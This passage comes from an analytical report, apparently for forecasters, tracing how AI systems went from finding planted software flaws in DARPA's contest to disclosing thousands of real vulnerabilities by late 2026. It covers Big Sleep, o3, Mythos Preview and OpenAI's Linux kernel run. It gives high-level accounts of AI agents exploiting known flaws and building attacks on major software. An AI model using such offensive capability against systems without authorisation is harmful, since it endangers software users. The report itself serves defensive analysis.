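| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Real flaws announced | 1 | 18 |
| Budget | A few hundred dollars | Up to $135,000 per team |

Carney described the semifinal budget on an OpenSSF podcast. In the final, teams spent an average of about $51,000 each, at least a hundred times the semifinal budget.

Some of the rise in the planted-flaw score probably came from easier flaws and larger budgets. The ordinary fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran found 54% of the final's flaws by itself, a higher share than all the semifinal systems together found in the semifinal. Fuzzing had not improved much in a year, so either the semifinal's flaws were harder or its systems had too little computing power to search properly. However, the scores understate the improvement, because the semifinal score combines the finds of nearly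 40 systems and the final score those of only seven.

The rise in real finds is also smaller when measured per project. The rate roughly tripled, from 0.2 (one find in five projects) to about 0.64 (18 in 28), and even that increase could be chance. If real flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, one find in five projects gives a 95% interval for the true rate of about 0.005 to 1.1 per project, which easily includes 0.64. Some projects had also joined OSS-Fuzz only because the contest's organisers wanted to use them, so nobody had fuzzed them for years beforehand.

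The order of events also counts against this theory. The systems found the SQLite bug while they were still missing almost two-thirds of the planted flaws, so the first real find did not follow a high score. That find encouraged others, including the Google team behind Big Sleep, an AI agent that soon found another flaw in SQLite. Carney says that the contest teams then found and disclosed hundreds of vulnerabilities while preparing for the final. He gives no exact number or confirmation rate, but if he is even roughly right, the 18 flaws announced in 2025 were a small part of what the systems had already found.

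Tyler Nighswander of Theori, who had also been on the winning team in 2016, said in DARPA's podcast that the teams had been fairly confident of finding planted flaws. They were surprised when practice runs turned up real ones that the software's developers did not know about. Carney recalls that some finalists remained sceptical about the whole idea even while competing.

### From the contest to other software

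After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $1.4 million more to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had awarded $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a post about its work since the contest, FuzzingBrain's team reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). These totals may overlap, so they can't simply be added.

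The 2025 finalists found dozens of flaws in widely used software within seven months, whereas Mayhem's first clearly dated public find came about three years after its win. The more realistic contest probably helped. A system built for DECREE had to be adapted to ordinary programs, while the 2025 systems already worked on real projects set up for OSS-Fuzz, as many other projects are. But language models also improved during those seven months, and DARPA was paying for results.

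The teams still had to modify their systems to look for real flaws instead of planted ones, and to write reports for people instead of a scoring program. A forecaster in August 2025 had good reason to expect more discoveries, mainly because the systems had already found real flaws in the same kind of software. Without those finds, a score of 86% on planted flaws would have justified much less confidence.

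## Language models find their first new flaws, 2023 to mid-2025

The contest finalists ran fuzzers alongside their language models, so it is hard to tell what the models could have found alone. Other researchers had a model do the whole job of a human flaw-hunter, who explores the software, guesses where a flaw might be and tests the guess. Most of these researchers began with flaws that people had already reported.

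### With a description and without one

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and other open-source software. They gave each flaw's public description to an agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4 and let it try five times. It exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once, at an average cost of $3.52 a try. Nine other models exploited none. Without the descriptions, the GPT-4 agent exploited one of the 15 (7%).

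Fifteen flaws is a small sample, but chance can't easily explain a drop from 13 to 1. The 95% interval is about 60% to 98% for 13 out of 15, and nearly zero to 32% for 1 out of 15.

The two scores correspond roughly to levels 1 and 2 on the scale of novelty. A description tells the agent which program is faulty, often which part of it, and what kind of mistake to look for. Without one, the agent usually chose one kind of attack, tried several versions of it and never tried another kind. It also took slightly fewer steps than it did with a description, 21 on average compared with 24, although it had far more to search. A patch that fixes the flaw can be as useful as a description. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, write that a patch "provides a roadmap to the bug".

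The 7% figure understates how well the agent could find flaws because it counts only those the agent also exploited. Fang and colleagues separately checked whether the agent had identified the right flaw. It had for five of the 15 (33%), which is the better figure for a forecast about discovery.

The agent exploited 13 of 15 flaws when given descriptions but only one of the five it identified by itself, which is a little odd. Luck may explain some of the gap, since a single try succeeded only 40% of the time even with a description. But the descriptions may also have helped the agent in some way besides identifying the flaws.

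*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) pointed out that the agent could search the web. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most only a few lines long, through links in the official US vulnerability database. An agent told which flaw to look for could have copied the exploit. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include.

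He also objected that 15 flaws are a tiny fraction of the thousands reported each year, and that choosing flaws that were easy to reproduce may have made the results misleading. Nobody could check whether the agent had looked up exploits, because Fang and colleagues had not released their code or the agent's output. OpenAI had asked them to keep the prompts private.

These objections weaken the 87% figure more than the 33% figure. Without a description, the agent had no particular exploit to look up, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised those. Rohlf concluded that there was little evidence that such agents could discover complex or novel flaws. That was a fair summary of the paper in April 2024, but stronger evidence appeared later that year.

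### Published flaws with the name of zero-days

Two months later the same group tested a team of GPT-4 agents on 14 known flaws in web software, all published after the model's training data ended (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*). The agents received no descriptions of the flaws. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries, and 18% of single tries succeeded.

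The rise from 7% to 42% in two months may partly reflect an easier second set of flaws. Zhu and colleagues also ran a single GPT-4 agent without descriptions, much like the one that had scored 7% in April, and it scored roughly 21%, about half as much as the team of agents. With so few flaws, the difference between 7% and 21% could also be chance.

The paper's title has caused more confusion than its numbers. Zhu and colleagues used "zero-day" to mean a flaw unknown to whoever runs the software, and in the test they withheld published descriptions of the flaws from the agents. Schneier wrote at the time, in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, that the agents were not finding new vulnerabilities. Yet *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the targets as "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities". Anyone who used that survey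 to settle a forecast would wrongly date the first new find to June 2024, based on a level 2 result.

The agents may have found a new flaw anyway. In one run they exploited something other than the flaw in the test, which Zhu and colleagues mention only as a step toward the intended target. It could have been an unreported flaw, or just something the software allows administrators to do.

### Better scores from the same model

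Google's Project Zero had been working since mid-2023 on an agent called Naptime. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google's Naptime Framework to Boost Vulnerability Research with AI*, Project Zero presented it on 20 June 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested it on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's benchmark of artificial programs with planted flaws. No model could have seen these programs in training. Meta had reported that language models scored low on the benchmark and concluded that, in their present state, they were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

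Glazunov and Brand thought that the test was unrealistically hard. A model had to read a program and reply at once with an input that would break it, without writing down any reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, run the program, look at the result and try again, and it checked each answer automatically. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the simpler group of problems, where 1.00 means that it solved them all:

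| Method | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Extra attempts helped, but changing the method helped much more. On the harder problems, the best score rose from 0.24 in Meta's paper to 0.76 with Naptime. Some of these problems had an easy solution that Meta had not intended, and when Glazunov and Brand removed it, the best score fell to 0.58.

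Meta's low scores were therefore largely a result of how it had tested the models. Glazunov and Brand warned that weak testing could cause people to overlook a breakthrough, and a forecaster who accepted Meta's conclusion would have expected the first new find much too late. Glazunov and Brand were also cautious about their own result, since each test program was sure to contain a flaw and took its input in the same way, whereas much of a researcher's work is deciding where to look. They wrote that "substantial progress is still needed" before such tools could matter in their daily work.

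### A flaw in SQLite

By October, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind, and the agent had found a flaw in the database SQLite. Google Project Zero reported it to SQLite's developers early that month. They fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

Google's team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. It then gave the agent one change at a time and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed. The team argued that starting from a specific change removes much of the ambiguity from the search and suits current models better than an open-ended search. In *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Willison identified this as a key insight of Google's account, published on 1 November 2024.

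The find belongs at level 3 because the agent had a lead, the change it started from. It is at the upper end of that level because Google's team described the flaw as only loosely related to the change, and nobody had told the agent to look where it found the flaw. In the successful run, the agent began with a vague idea about one part of the code and ended up with a slightly different bug. According to the team, human researchers often work like this too.

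### What Google claimed as a first

Google's team believed that this was the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used, real-world software. These conditions exclude other candidates. The SQLite flaw from DARPA's semifinal was less serious than what Google's team was looking for. AI-written fuzz targets had already exposed new flaws, but in those cases a fuzzer did the searching.

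A week before Google's post, Dark Reading's *Open Source LLM Tool Sniffs Out Python Zero-Days* (2024) reported the release of Vulnhuntr, which uses Anthropic's Claude to search programs written in Python, a language in which memory errors are rare. According to Cyber Security News, Vulnhuntr had found more than a dozen zero-days within a few hours of running.

The rival claim that is hardest to rule out comes from one person, Ortega. In *Re: AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results*, a mailing list post from August, Ortega (2024) wrote that almost six months earlier he had found a real memory bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, using a simple tool and a model from the French company Mistral. He disputed the "first" in Google's later announcement, and MalwareTips' *Google Researchers Claim First Vulnerability Found Using AI* dates his find to April and its publication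 to June. Google's claim may still hold if Ortega's tool was too simple to count as an agent. But for a forecaster asking when a language model would first find a new flaw in serious software, the answer is probably spring 2024, about half a year before Big Sleep.

### An attempt to find it again by fuzzing

Big Sleep's team also investigated why fuzzers had missed the flaw. OSS-Fuzz tested SQLite without the optional component that contained it, and another common set-up used an older version of the code that did not have the flaw. The team then ran AFL on the same program it had given the agent, after checking that AFL's starting inputs contained the necessary keywords. AFL did not find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time, and additional hints made little difference. AFL seemed able to find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to one that triggered it.

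AFL's failure to find the flaw in 150 processor-hours is decent evidence that the flaw was not trivial, but it doesn't establish that the agent was an advance over existing tools. That is only about six days on a single processor, and Google says projects in OSS-Fuzz have had hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. AFL is also poorly suited to testing a database, as the team admitted, because most of its random changes produce commands that the database rejects immediately. Google doesn't report how many runs or hours the agent used. The team thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

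In its headline about the find, ITPro advised readers not to hold their breath for game-changing AI bug-hunting tools "any time soon". Mozilla announced its 271 Firefox fixes seventeen months later. The headline gave no date, so whether the forecast was wrong depends on what "soon" means.

### Big Sleep in 2025

In July 2025 Google announced another SQLite flaw. This time the lead came from Google's threat intelligence staff, who had signs that attackers were preparing to use a flaw unknown to SQLite's developers. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, writes that, as far as Google knew, this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attempt. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, explains that a person doing the same job would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand.

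The flaw was a zero-day by the definition used here, but attackers already knew about it, and the agent found it with help from evidence about them. Anyone forecasting "new" finds should specify whether such a case counts.

The first larger batch came in August, when Google's head of security announced 20 flaws in open-source software, including ImageMagick and the video library FFmpeg, as Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* reported. A human expert checked each report before Google sent it. Google withheld the details until the developers had fixed the flaws, so outsiders could not yet judge their severity.

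These reports added to an existing queue for the people who received them. In *fuzzer and security issues*, Michael (2025) told fellow FFmpeg developers that 17 security flaws from OSS-Fuzz were still open, that new issues seemed to be arriving faster, and that "fully AI" reports from Big Sleep were now also coming in. He said the stream of security issues was one reason the next release was late.

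### One hundred runs of o3

Google's accounts describe successes and seldom mention how many attempts they took. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) gives the number of attempts. Heelan, a security researcher, had found a flaw by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and he used it as a benchmark for o3, a new OpenAI model. He gave the model code to read and the class of flaw to look for. It had no tools and could not run anything.

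In the first experiment, Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code and ran the same request 100 times. It found the flaw he had found in eight runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan also counted 28 false reports. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 never found it. Heelan described o3 as two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7, but the difference between eight and three could easily be luck.

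This test was between levels 1 and 2. Heelan gave the model the class of the flaw but no description of it, and included just enough of the surrounding code for the flaw to be visible. He tried to choose the code by a rule that an automated system could also follow, but he knew where the flaw was when he set the rule's limits.

For the second experiment he gave the model about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times, and it found the benchmark flaw only once. The fall from eight to one is unlikely to be chance, so the extra code did make the search harder. But while reading the other reports, Heelan came across a similar, real flaw that he hadn't known about. From it he learned that the fix he had proposed for the benchmark flaw was inadequate. When he went back to the first experiment, he noticed that some of o3's reports contained the same mistake about the fix and others did not.

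On the larger body of code, the model found the new flaw about as often as the known one, in roughly one run in 100. Each rate is based on a single success, so the true rates could be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. Still, the known flaw was not obviously easier to find when the model had no description of either. The number of runs mattered greatly, because at a 1% success rate, ten runs would have given only about a 10% chance of finding the new flaw.

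Heelan's find arguably reaches level 4, since the model had a class of flaw to look for but no earlier flaw as a lead. One reader commented that finding a flaw so closely related to the benchmark was hardly surprising, and that Heelan had really discovered it himself while reading through false reports. Both points have some force. Heelan had chosen this code because he already knew that it contained one such flaw, and he put the ratio of good reports to bad ones at about 1 to 50. He replied that a model can be treated like a fuzzer, so it doesn't matter if 99% of its answers are nonsense as long as they can be checked reliably, but in this experiment he checked them by reading the reports himself.

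### From known flaws to new ones

One more case has usable dates. XBOW, a company that builds an AI tool for testing websites, began with exercises designed to train security professionals. In July, de Moor (2024) announced in *Introducing XBOW* that the tool had passed 75% of 543 such tests without human help. The company then turned to real software and published its first find, in a popular question-and-answer program, no earlier than September.

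| Case | Success on known or planted flaws | First new find | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI-written fuzz targets | August 2023 | By January 2024 | About 5 months |
| GPT-4 agents of Fang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues | April 2024 with descriptions, June 2024 without | None confirmed in either paper | Open |
| Naptime and Big Sleep | June 2024 | Early October 2024 | About 3½ months |
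| XBOW | July 2024 | September 2024 at the earliest | At least 8 weeks |
| Heelan's test of o3 | May 2025 | May 2025 | None (same set of experiments) |

Most of these dates are publication dates, and Google had worked on Naptime for about a year before publishing any scores. In January 2024, *Scaling security with AI* (Google, 2024) reported the two flaws listed at the end of the first row, ten months before Google reported the larger batch of 26.

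The intervals are short, but they probably depend more on people's schedules than on the models. Big Sleep's successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that Glazunov and Brand had tested in June. After that test, the team improved the agent and ran its first large experiment on real software. XBOW (2025) describes its early benchmarks as a starting point, after which the company "decided to let the system loose on real software". If either team had tried real software sooner, the interval might have been shorter or even negative. Google did not need newer models to write its fuzz targets either. SC Media reported that all 26 flaws came from targets written by code-bison, an older model, although Google's system could also use newer ones.

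The best-known results reached level 1 in April 2024, level 2 in June, level 3 in October and level 4 the following May. This steady progression partly reflects which results became famous. Ortega seems to have found his bug without a lead, and it dates from around the time of the level 1 result.

### The attempts nobody published

Every interval in the table except the open one comes from a project that succeeded, and successful projects are the ones that publish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 teams did well on known flaws in 2024 and four of them, or one in ten, found a new one within six months. The table would look the same if all 40 had done so, because it would list only the few whose dates are public.

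Heelan wrote that since GPT-4 the results on real problems had "never quite lived up to the hope or the hype", which suggests that many disappointing trials went unreported. His own post covers one flaw from a larger benchmark, the one whose test led to a new find, and leaves o3's results on the others for later. NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* describes a rare broad test, the CyberGym benchmark, in which models found 15 zero-days despite finding only about 2% of the flaws overall. Neither a low nor a high score on known flaws settled whether a model would find new ones.

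Google's fuzzing project is the most useful exception, because its reports include the projects where it found no flaws. By January 2024 it had tried AI-written fuzz targets on more than 300 projects, reached more code in 160 of them and found two new flaws, or one for every 80 projects where coverage improved. By November it had reached more code in 272 projects and found 26 flaws, or about one for every ten. Some of that increase must come from running the targets for longer. For other projects, even the best AI-written targets never worked.

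## From single finds to thousands, late 2025 to December 2026

In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers released fixes for twelve security flaws, all found by an AI system. Intelligibberish's *AI Finds 12 Zero-Days in OpenSSL That Humans Missed for 25 Years* (2026) credits AISLE, which had argued that each better model exposes flaws that could not be found before. Three of the twelve had been in the code since 1998–2000. The article names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model AISLE used, but Anthropic did not release it until 5 February, so either AISLE had early access or the article is wrong about the model.

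By early March, Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). According to VentureBeat, reviewers inside and outside Anthropic vetted each candidate before the company disclosed it. The model also found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

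Around the same time, Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, gave a talk about flaws that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had found in the Linux kernel, including one that had gone unnoticed for 23 years. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports that Carlini had never found a flaw of this kind before and now had several.

If sustained yield means dozens of confirmed flaws a month in widely used software, it began in early 2026, based on these results. With a lower threshold of ten a month, the start would move back into 2025, since DARPA's finalists found 83 flaws in the seven months to March. Most people heard about the change only in April, so a forecaster who relies on headlines would probably date it at least two months too late.

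### A thousand runs for under $20,000

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, after about a month of testing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious find was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network, and the runs produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on the video library FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed, along with several others. The 16-year-old flaw was not very dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

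The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but that figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. The $20,000 spent on all thousand runs is a better number for a forecast, though even that may slightly understate the cost, since another thousand runs could easily miss this flaw.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, since maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. This is evidence that the model judges severity well, but it tells us little about how many of the flaws were new. For many unpublished flaws, Anthropic released a hash, a short code computed from a document. Changing the document changes the code, so when the company later publishes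 the details, anyone can confirm that it already had them in April. This practice is useful to forecasters because it lets them date a discovery to months before its publication.

### From 38,000 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave early access to the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, which included Microsoft, Apple, Google and Anthropic itself. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners used the model to search their own software and open-source projects for flaws. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

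Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software and published running totals. The Decoder (2026) reported the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) lists those for 2 November on its disclosure dashboard. The totals cover several Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
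| Judged real by those firms | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the reviewing firm judges the flaw real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers do not plan to fix it, so the 94% is not a rate of new discoveries. Nearly two-thirds of the reports to maintainers went out without an outside firm's check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

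Patches are the most reliable measure, though a slow one. Their number rose by 532 between the two dates, or about 100 a month. OSS-Fuzz, the largest public fuzzing service, had been finding about 140 vulnerabilities a month, so one company's AI search was producing patches at a broadly similar rate. Comparing candidates instead would have made the AI search look far ahead.

Most of the gap between candidates and patches comes from a shortage of people to check the findings. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported in October that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Several maintainers had already asked it in the spring to slow down. Forecasts of how many flaws AI will bring to light therefore depend partly on how many reviewers someone will pay for.

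### A sceptic's count

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has kept an independent tally since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) lists 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, an average of 63 a month and about 0.5% of all CVEs published that year. Garrity also found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the figure of 217 in the trade press.

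The ledger's count of 217 fixes is almost certainly too low. Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 patches on the day the ledger was last updated, and Garrity's own tally of 442 CVEs is about twice the ledger's count. His tally is more reliable, but it leaves out most of the flaws Glasswing's partners found in their own products, because those companies usually credit their own staff.

Garrity also noticed that the number of duplicates in the ledger had jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. He took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings duplicated the company's other findings. If so, the jump is mostly evidence that Anthropic had been overcounting, and weaker evidence that others were fixing the flaws first.

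### Other companies, other models

In June OpenAI described a joint programme with the security company Trail of Bits, part of which used the public record of past flaws to search for similar ones in other projects. OpenAI wrote that the models were especially effective at this and uncovered many additional issues. These were level 3 finds. A large total can include many such finds of modest novelty, because a single old flaw can serve as a lead in hundreds of programs.

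The numbers for OpenAI's Codex Security, a tool that checks code changes, were even larger. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), it scanned 1.2 million changes in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity issues. OpenAI's work with the tool on open-source software had led to 14 CVEs. The flagged issues and the CVEs come from different code, so comparing them doesn't give a success rate. Only the CVEs have public identifiers that outsiders can look up.

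In October, Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reported on a search of 25 projects, which had an average of about 20 issues each. Some were protections that had silently stopped working, which a fuzzer that only detects crashes would probably miss, and some led to fixes in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers. Later that month, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased research model had built against Chrome, Safari, Android's lock screen, Windows and Linux. Few programs are better defended. Five successes over several months are good evidence that such finds were possible, but not of how often the model succeeded.

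By then the ability had also spread beyond American companies. TechSpot (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects. The same article describes a graph by the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, in which Linux releases from 6.9 to 6.19 each had about 500 CVEs before the number climbed to nearly 2,000. Linux began assigning CVE numbers to routine fixes before version 6.9 came out, so that policy can't explain the rise.

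### OpenAI's search of Linux

On 4 November, OpenAI published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which reported the largest single result of the year. In one run, its system validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber and gives a total of 1,724 flaws, of which the system exploited 948.

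DARPA's final in August 2025 cost about $20,000 for each real flaw announced, roughly sixteen times OpenAI's figure. The comparison is rough because the finalists spent most of their effort on planted flaws and repairs, and OpenAI's figure covers only the cost of using the model.

False alarms are a minor worry here, because the system exploited all 948 flaws. Novelty is harder to judge. According to the subheading of *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a third of the flaws "were being publicly discussed", but it doesn't give a date for the discussion. Linux developers review patches on public mailing lists, so if people began discussing the flaws after OpenAI reported them, the figure is not evidence about novelty. If they were discussing them before the run, about 316 of the 948 were already known, and finding them was at best level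 2. OpenAI's summary of the run describes the flaws as validated but not as new.

The less favourable reading still leaves about 632 new flaws, at roughly $1,900 each. That is far more than any earlier system had found in one program in a single run. A forecast of at least 500 new flaws would come true on either reading, but the outcome of a forecast of at least 900 would depend on which reading is correct.

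An overlap of a third would be high compared with the 13% Herr and colleagues found for the years before 2018, but not surprising, because many people were searching Linux with similar tools in 2026. It would also suggest, by the ecologists' method described earlier, that everyone else had found about a third of the flaws of this kind. Because similar tools tend to find the same flaws, the true share is probably lower, which would leave most such flaws for OpenAI's system to find first.

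### Whether April was a jump in discovery

Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI accepts the claim about exploiting flaws but doubts the one about finding them.

People had already used AI to find decades-old flaws before April, which weakens the most vivid argument for a leap, the age of the flaws. In a thousand cheap runs, a model found a flaw that OpenBSD's developers had missed for 27 years, but AISLE's earlier finds in OpenSSL were about as old, and the Linux flaw in Carlini's talk was 23 years old. A flaw's age measures how long people missed it, and they may have missed it because few of them looked in the right place.

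The rise in published flaws is harder to dismiss. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing brought a great deal of money as well as a new model. A company that receives free credits will search more of its code, and might have found many of the same flaws with an older model and the same budget. Palo Alto Networks, one of the partners, reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

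AISLE offered another reason for doubt by claiming that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Many people can run small models at once, so this would matter a lot if those models could also find such flaws. But recognising a flaw after someone else has found and published it is at best level 2. A model that can spot the mistake in the right piece of code may not be able to find that piece among millions of lines, and it may report the same mistake in sound code. In Heelan's experiment, o3 did much worse when it had more code to read.

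The best evidence against a leap comes from curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Its code is among the most heavily audited, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners on it before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. However, curl is a single program, and it may have had so few vulnerabilities left that a much better tool and a slightly better one could easily get the same result.

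The argument depends on comparing models given the same effort, and Carlini and colleagues come close to doing this. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and recorded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview produced 595. That suggests Mythos Preview makes a bit more than twice as many finds per run, though its runs may have cost more, and a crash is not necessarily a new vulnerability.

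Epoch AI judged in June that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite human researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models had already been very good. It thought the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. These would still matter in practice, since checking reports was the bottleneck for everyone.

### Companies with and without access

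In November Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, published a more careful test, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). He compared 13 companies and organisations that had access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that could not get it, because Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from its models. The 13 were Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM. The data cover the flaws each firm disclosed from October 2025 to September 2026, half a year on either side of the launch.

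The method compares growth rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms with access go from 20 flaws a month to 50, a factor of 2.5, while the others go from 4 to 5, a factor of 1.25. The method assumes that the first group's count would also have grown by a factor of 1.25 without access. The estimated effect of access is therefore 2.5 divided by 1.25, a doubling.

Mosk estimated that access raised disclosures by about 120%, or 36 extra flaws per firm each month. High-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Giving more weight to the largest firms implies that total disclosures roughly tripled. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected if disclosures in the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the launch.

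The extra flaws also seem to be new discoveries rather than old reports that companies had been holding back. A company reserves a CVE number before it publishes a flaw, and the median time between the two fell from 75 days to 22 among the Glasswing firms. Flaws found by the firms' own staff rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32. The increase extended beyond memory errors to flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, which roughly doubled. This is one of the study's more important results because automated search had long depended on errors that a program could detect.

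The comparison group is the weak point. Five firms account for about two-thirds of the Chinese flaws, and the two largest contributors, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Outside researchers obtained 44% of the Chinese CVE numbers through an independent issuer, which is not how Microsoft or Apple publishes its flaws. Chinese firms were also using weaker AI tools than many Western firms that lacked Mythos, so comparing against them may exaggerate what Mythos added.

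Mosk therefore also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. The estimated effect shrank to about 40%, with a 95% interval from a slight decrease to a little more than double. But this comparison ends in May, before the wider release, and the effect measured against Chinese firms was also fairly modest in the first two months, at roughly 27% and 68%. The earlier end date therefore probably explains some of the difference between 40% and 120%.

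Outside researchers without access to Mythos also reported about three times as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' products as before, which is evidence against a jump specific to Mythos. Most of the increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Publicly available AI models are an obvious explanation, but the records do not show what tools these newcomers used.

The study cannot separate the model's effect from that of the funding, because the launch partners received credits along with access. Together with the crash test, though, it makes a moderate position more likely than either extreme. Mythos Preview probably found about twice as many flaws as its predecessor for the same number of runs, and a large increase in searching, by many people with many tools, accounts for much of the remaining increase in finds.

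The estimate of 36 extra flaws per firm comes to about 470 a month for all 13, more than Garrity attributed to Anthropic in seven months. Yet Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within the first month. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws* cites a Reuters figure of over 100,000 flaws of all kinds from April to July, but does not give the number confirmed. The same project could pass or miss a target by a factor of fifty, depending on whether the forecast counts findings or disclosures.

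### What curl's inbox could have told a forecaster

In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, complained publicly about a flood of worthless AI-written reports. By October 2026 Anthropic described that complaint as outdated and wrote that maintainers now received high-quality reports. Such a shift looks like a promising indicator for forecasters, because maintainers discuss it openly and have no reason to flatter AI companies.

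But in the same month that Stenberg complained, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite that attackers were preparing to use. The reports curl received that summer made AI look much less capable than it was. The quality of the average unsolicited report depends largely on who sends it, and a person hoping for a quick reward can produce a hundred bad reports with a model that an expert could use to find a real flaw. The best reports are therefore a better guide to what the tools can do than typical ones.

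A more useful clue was that curl's maintainers began using AI scanners themselves before April 2026, after the first finds but before the largest yields. They knew the code, had to deal with every false alarm, and could stop using scanners that wasted their time.

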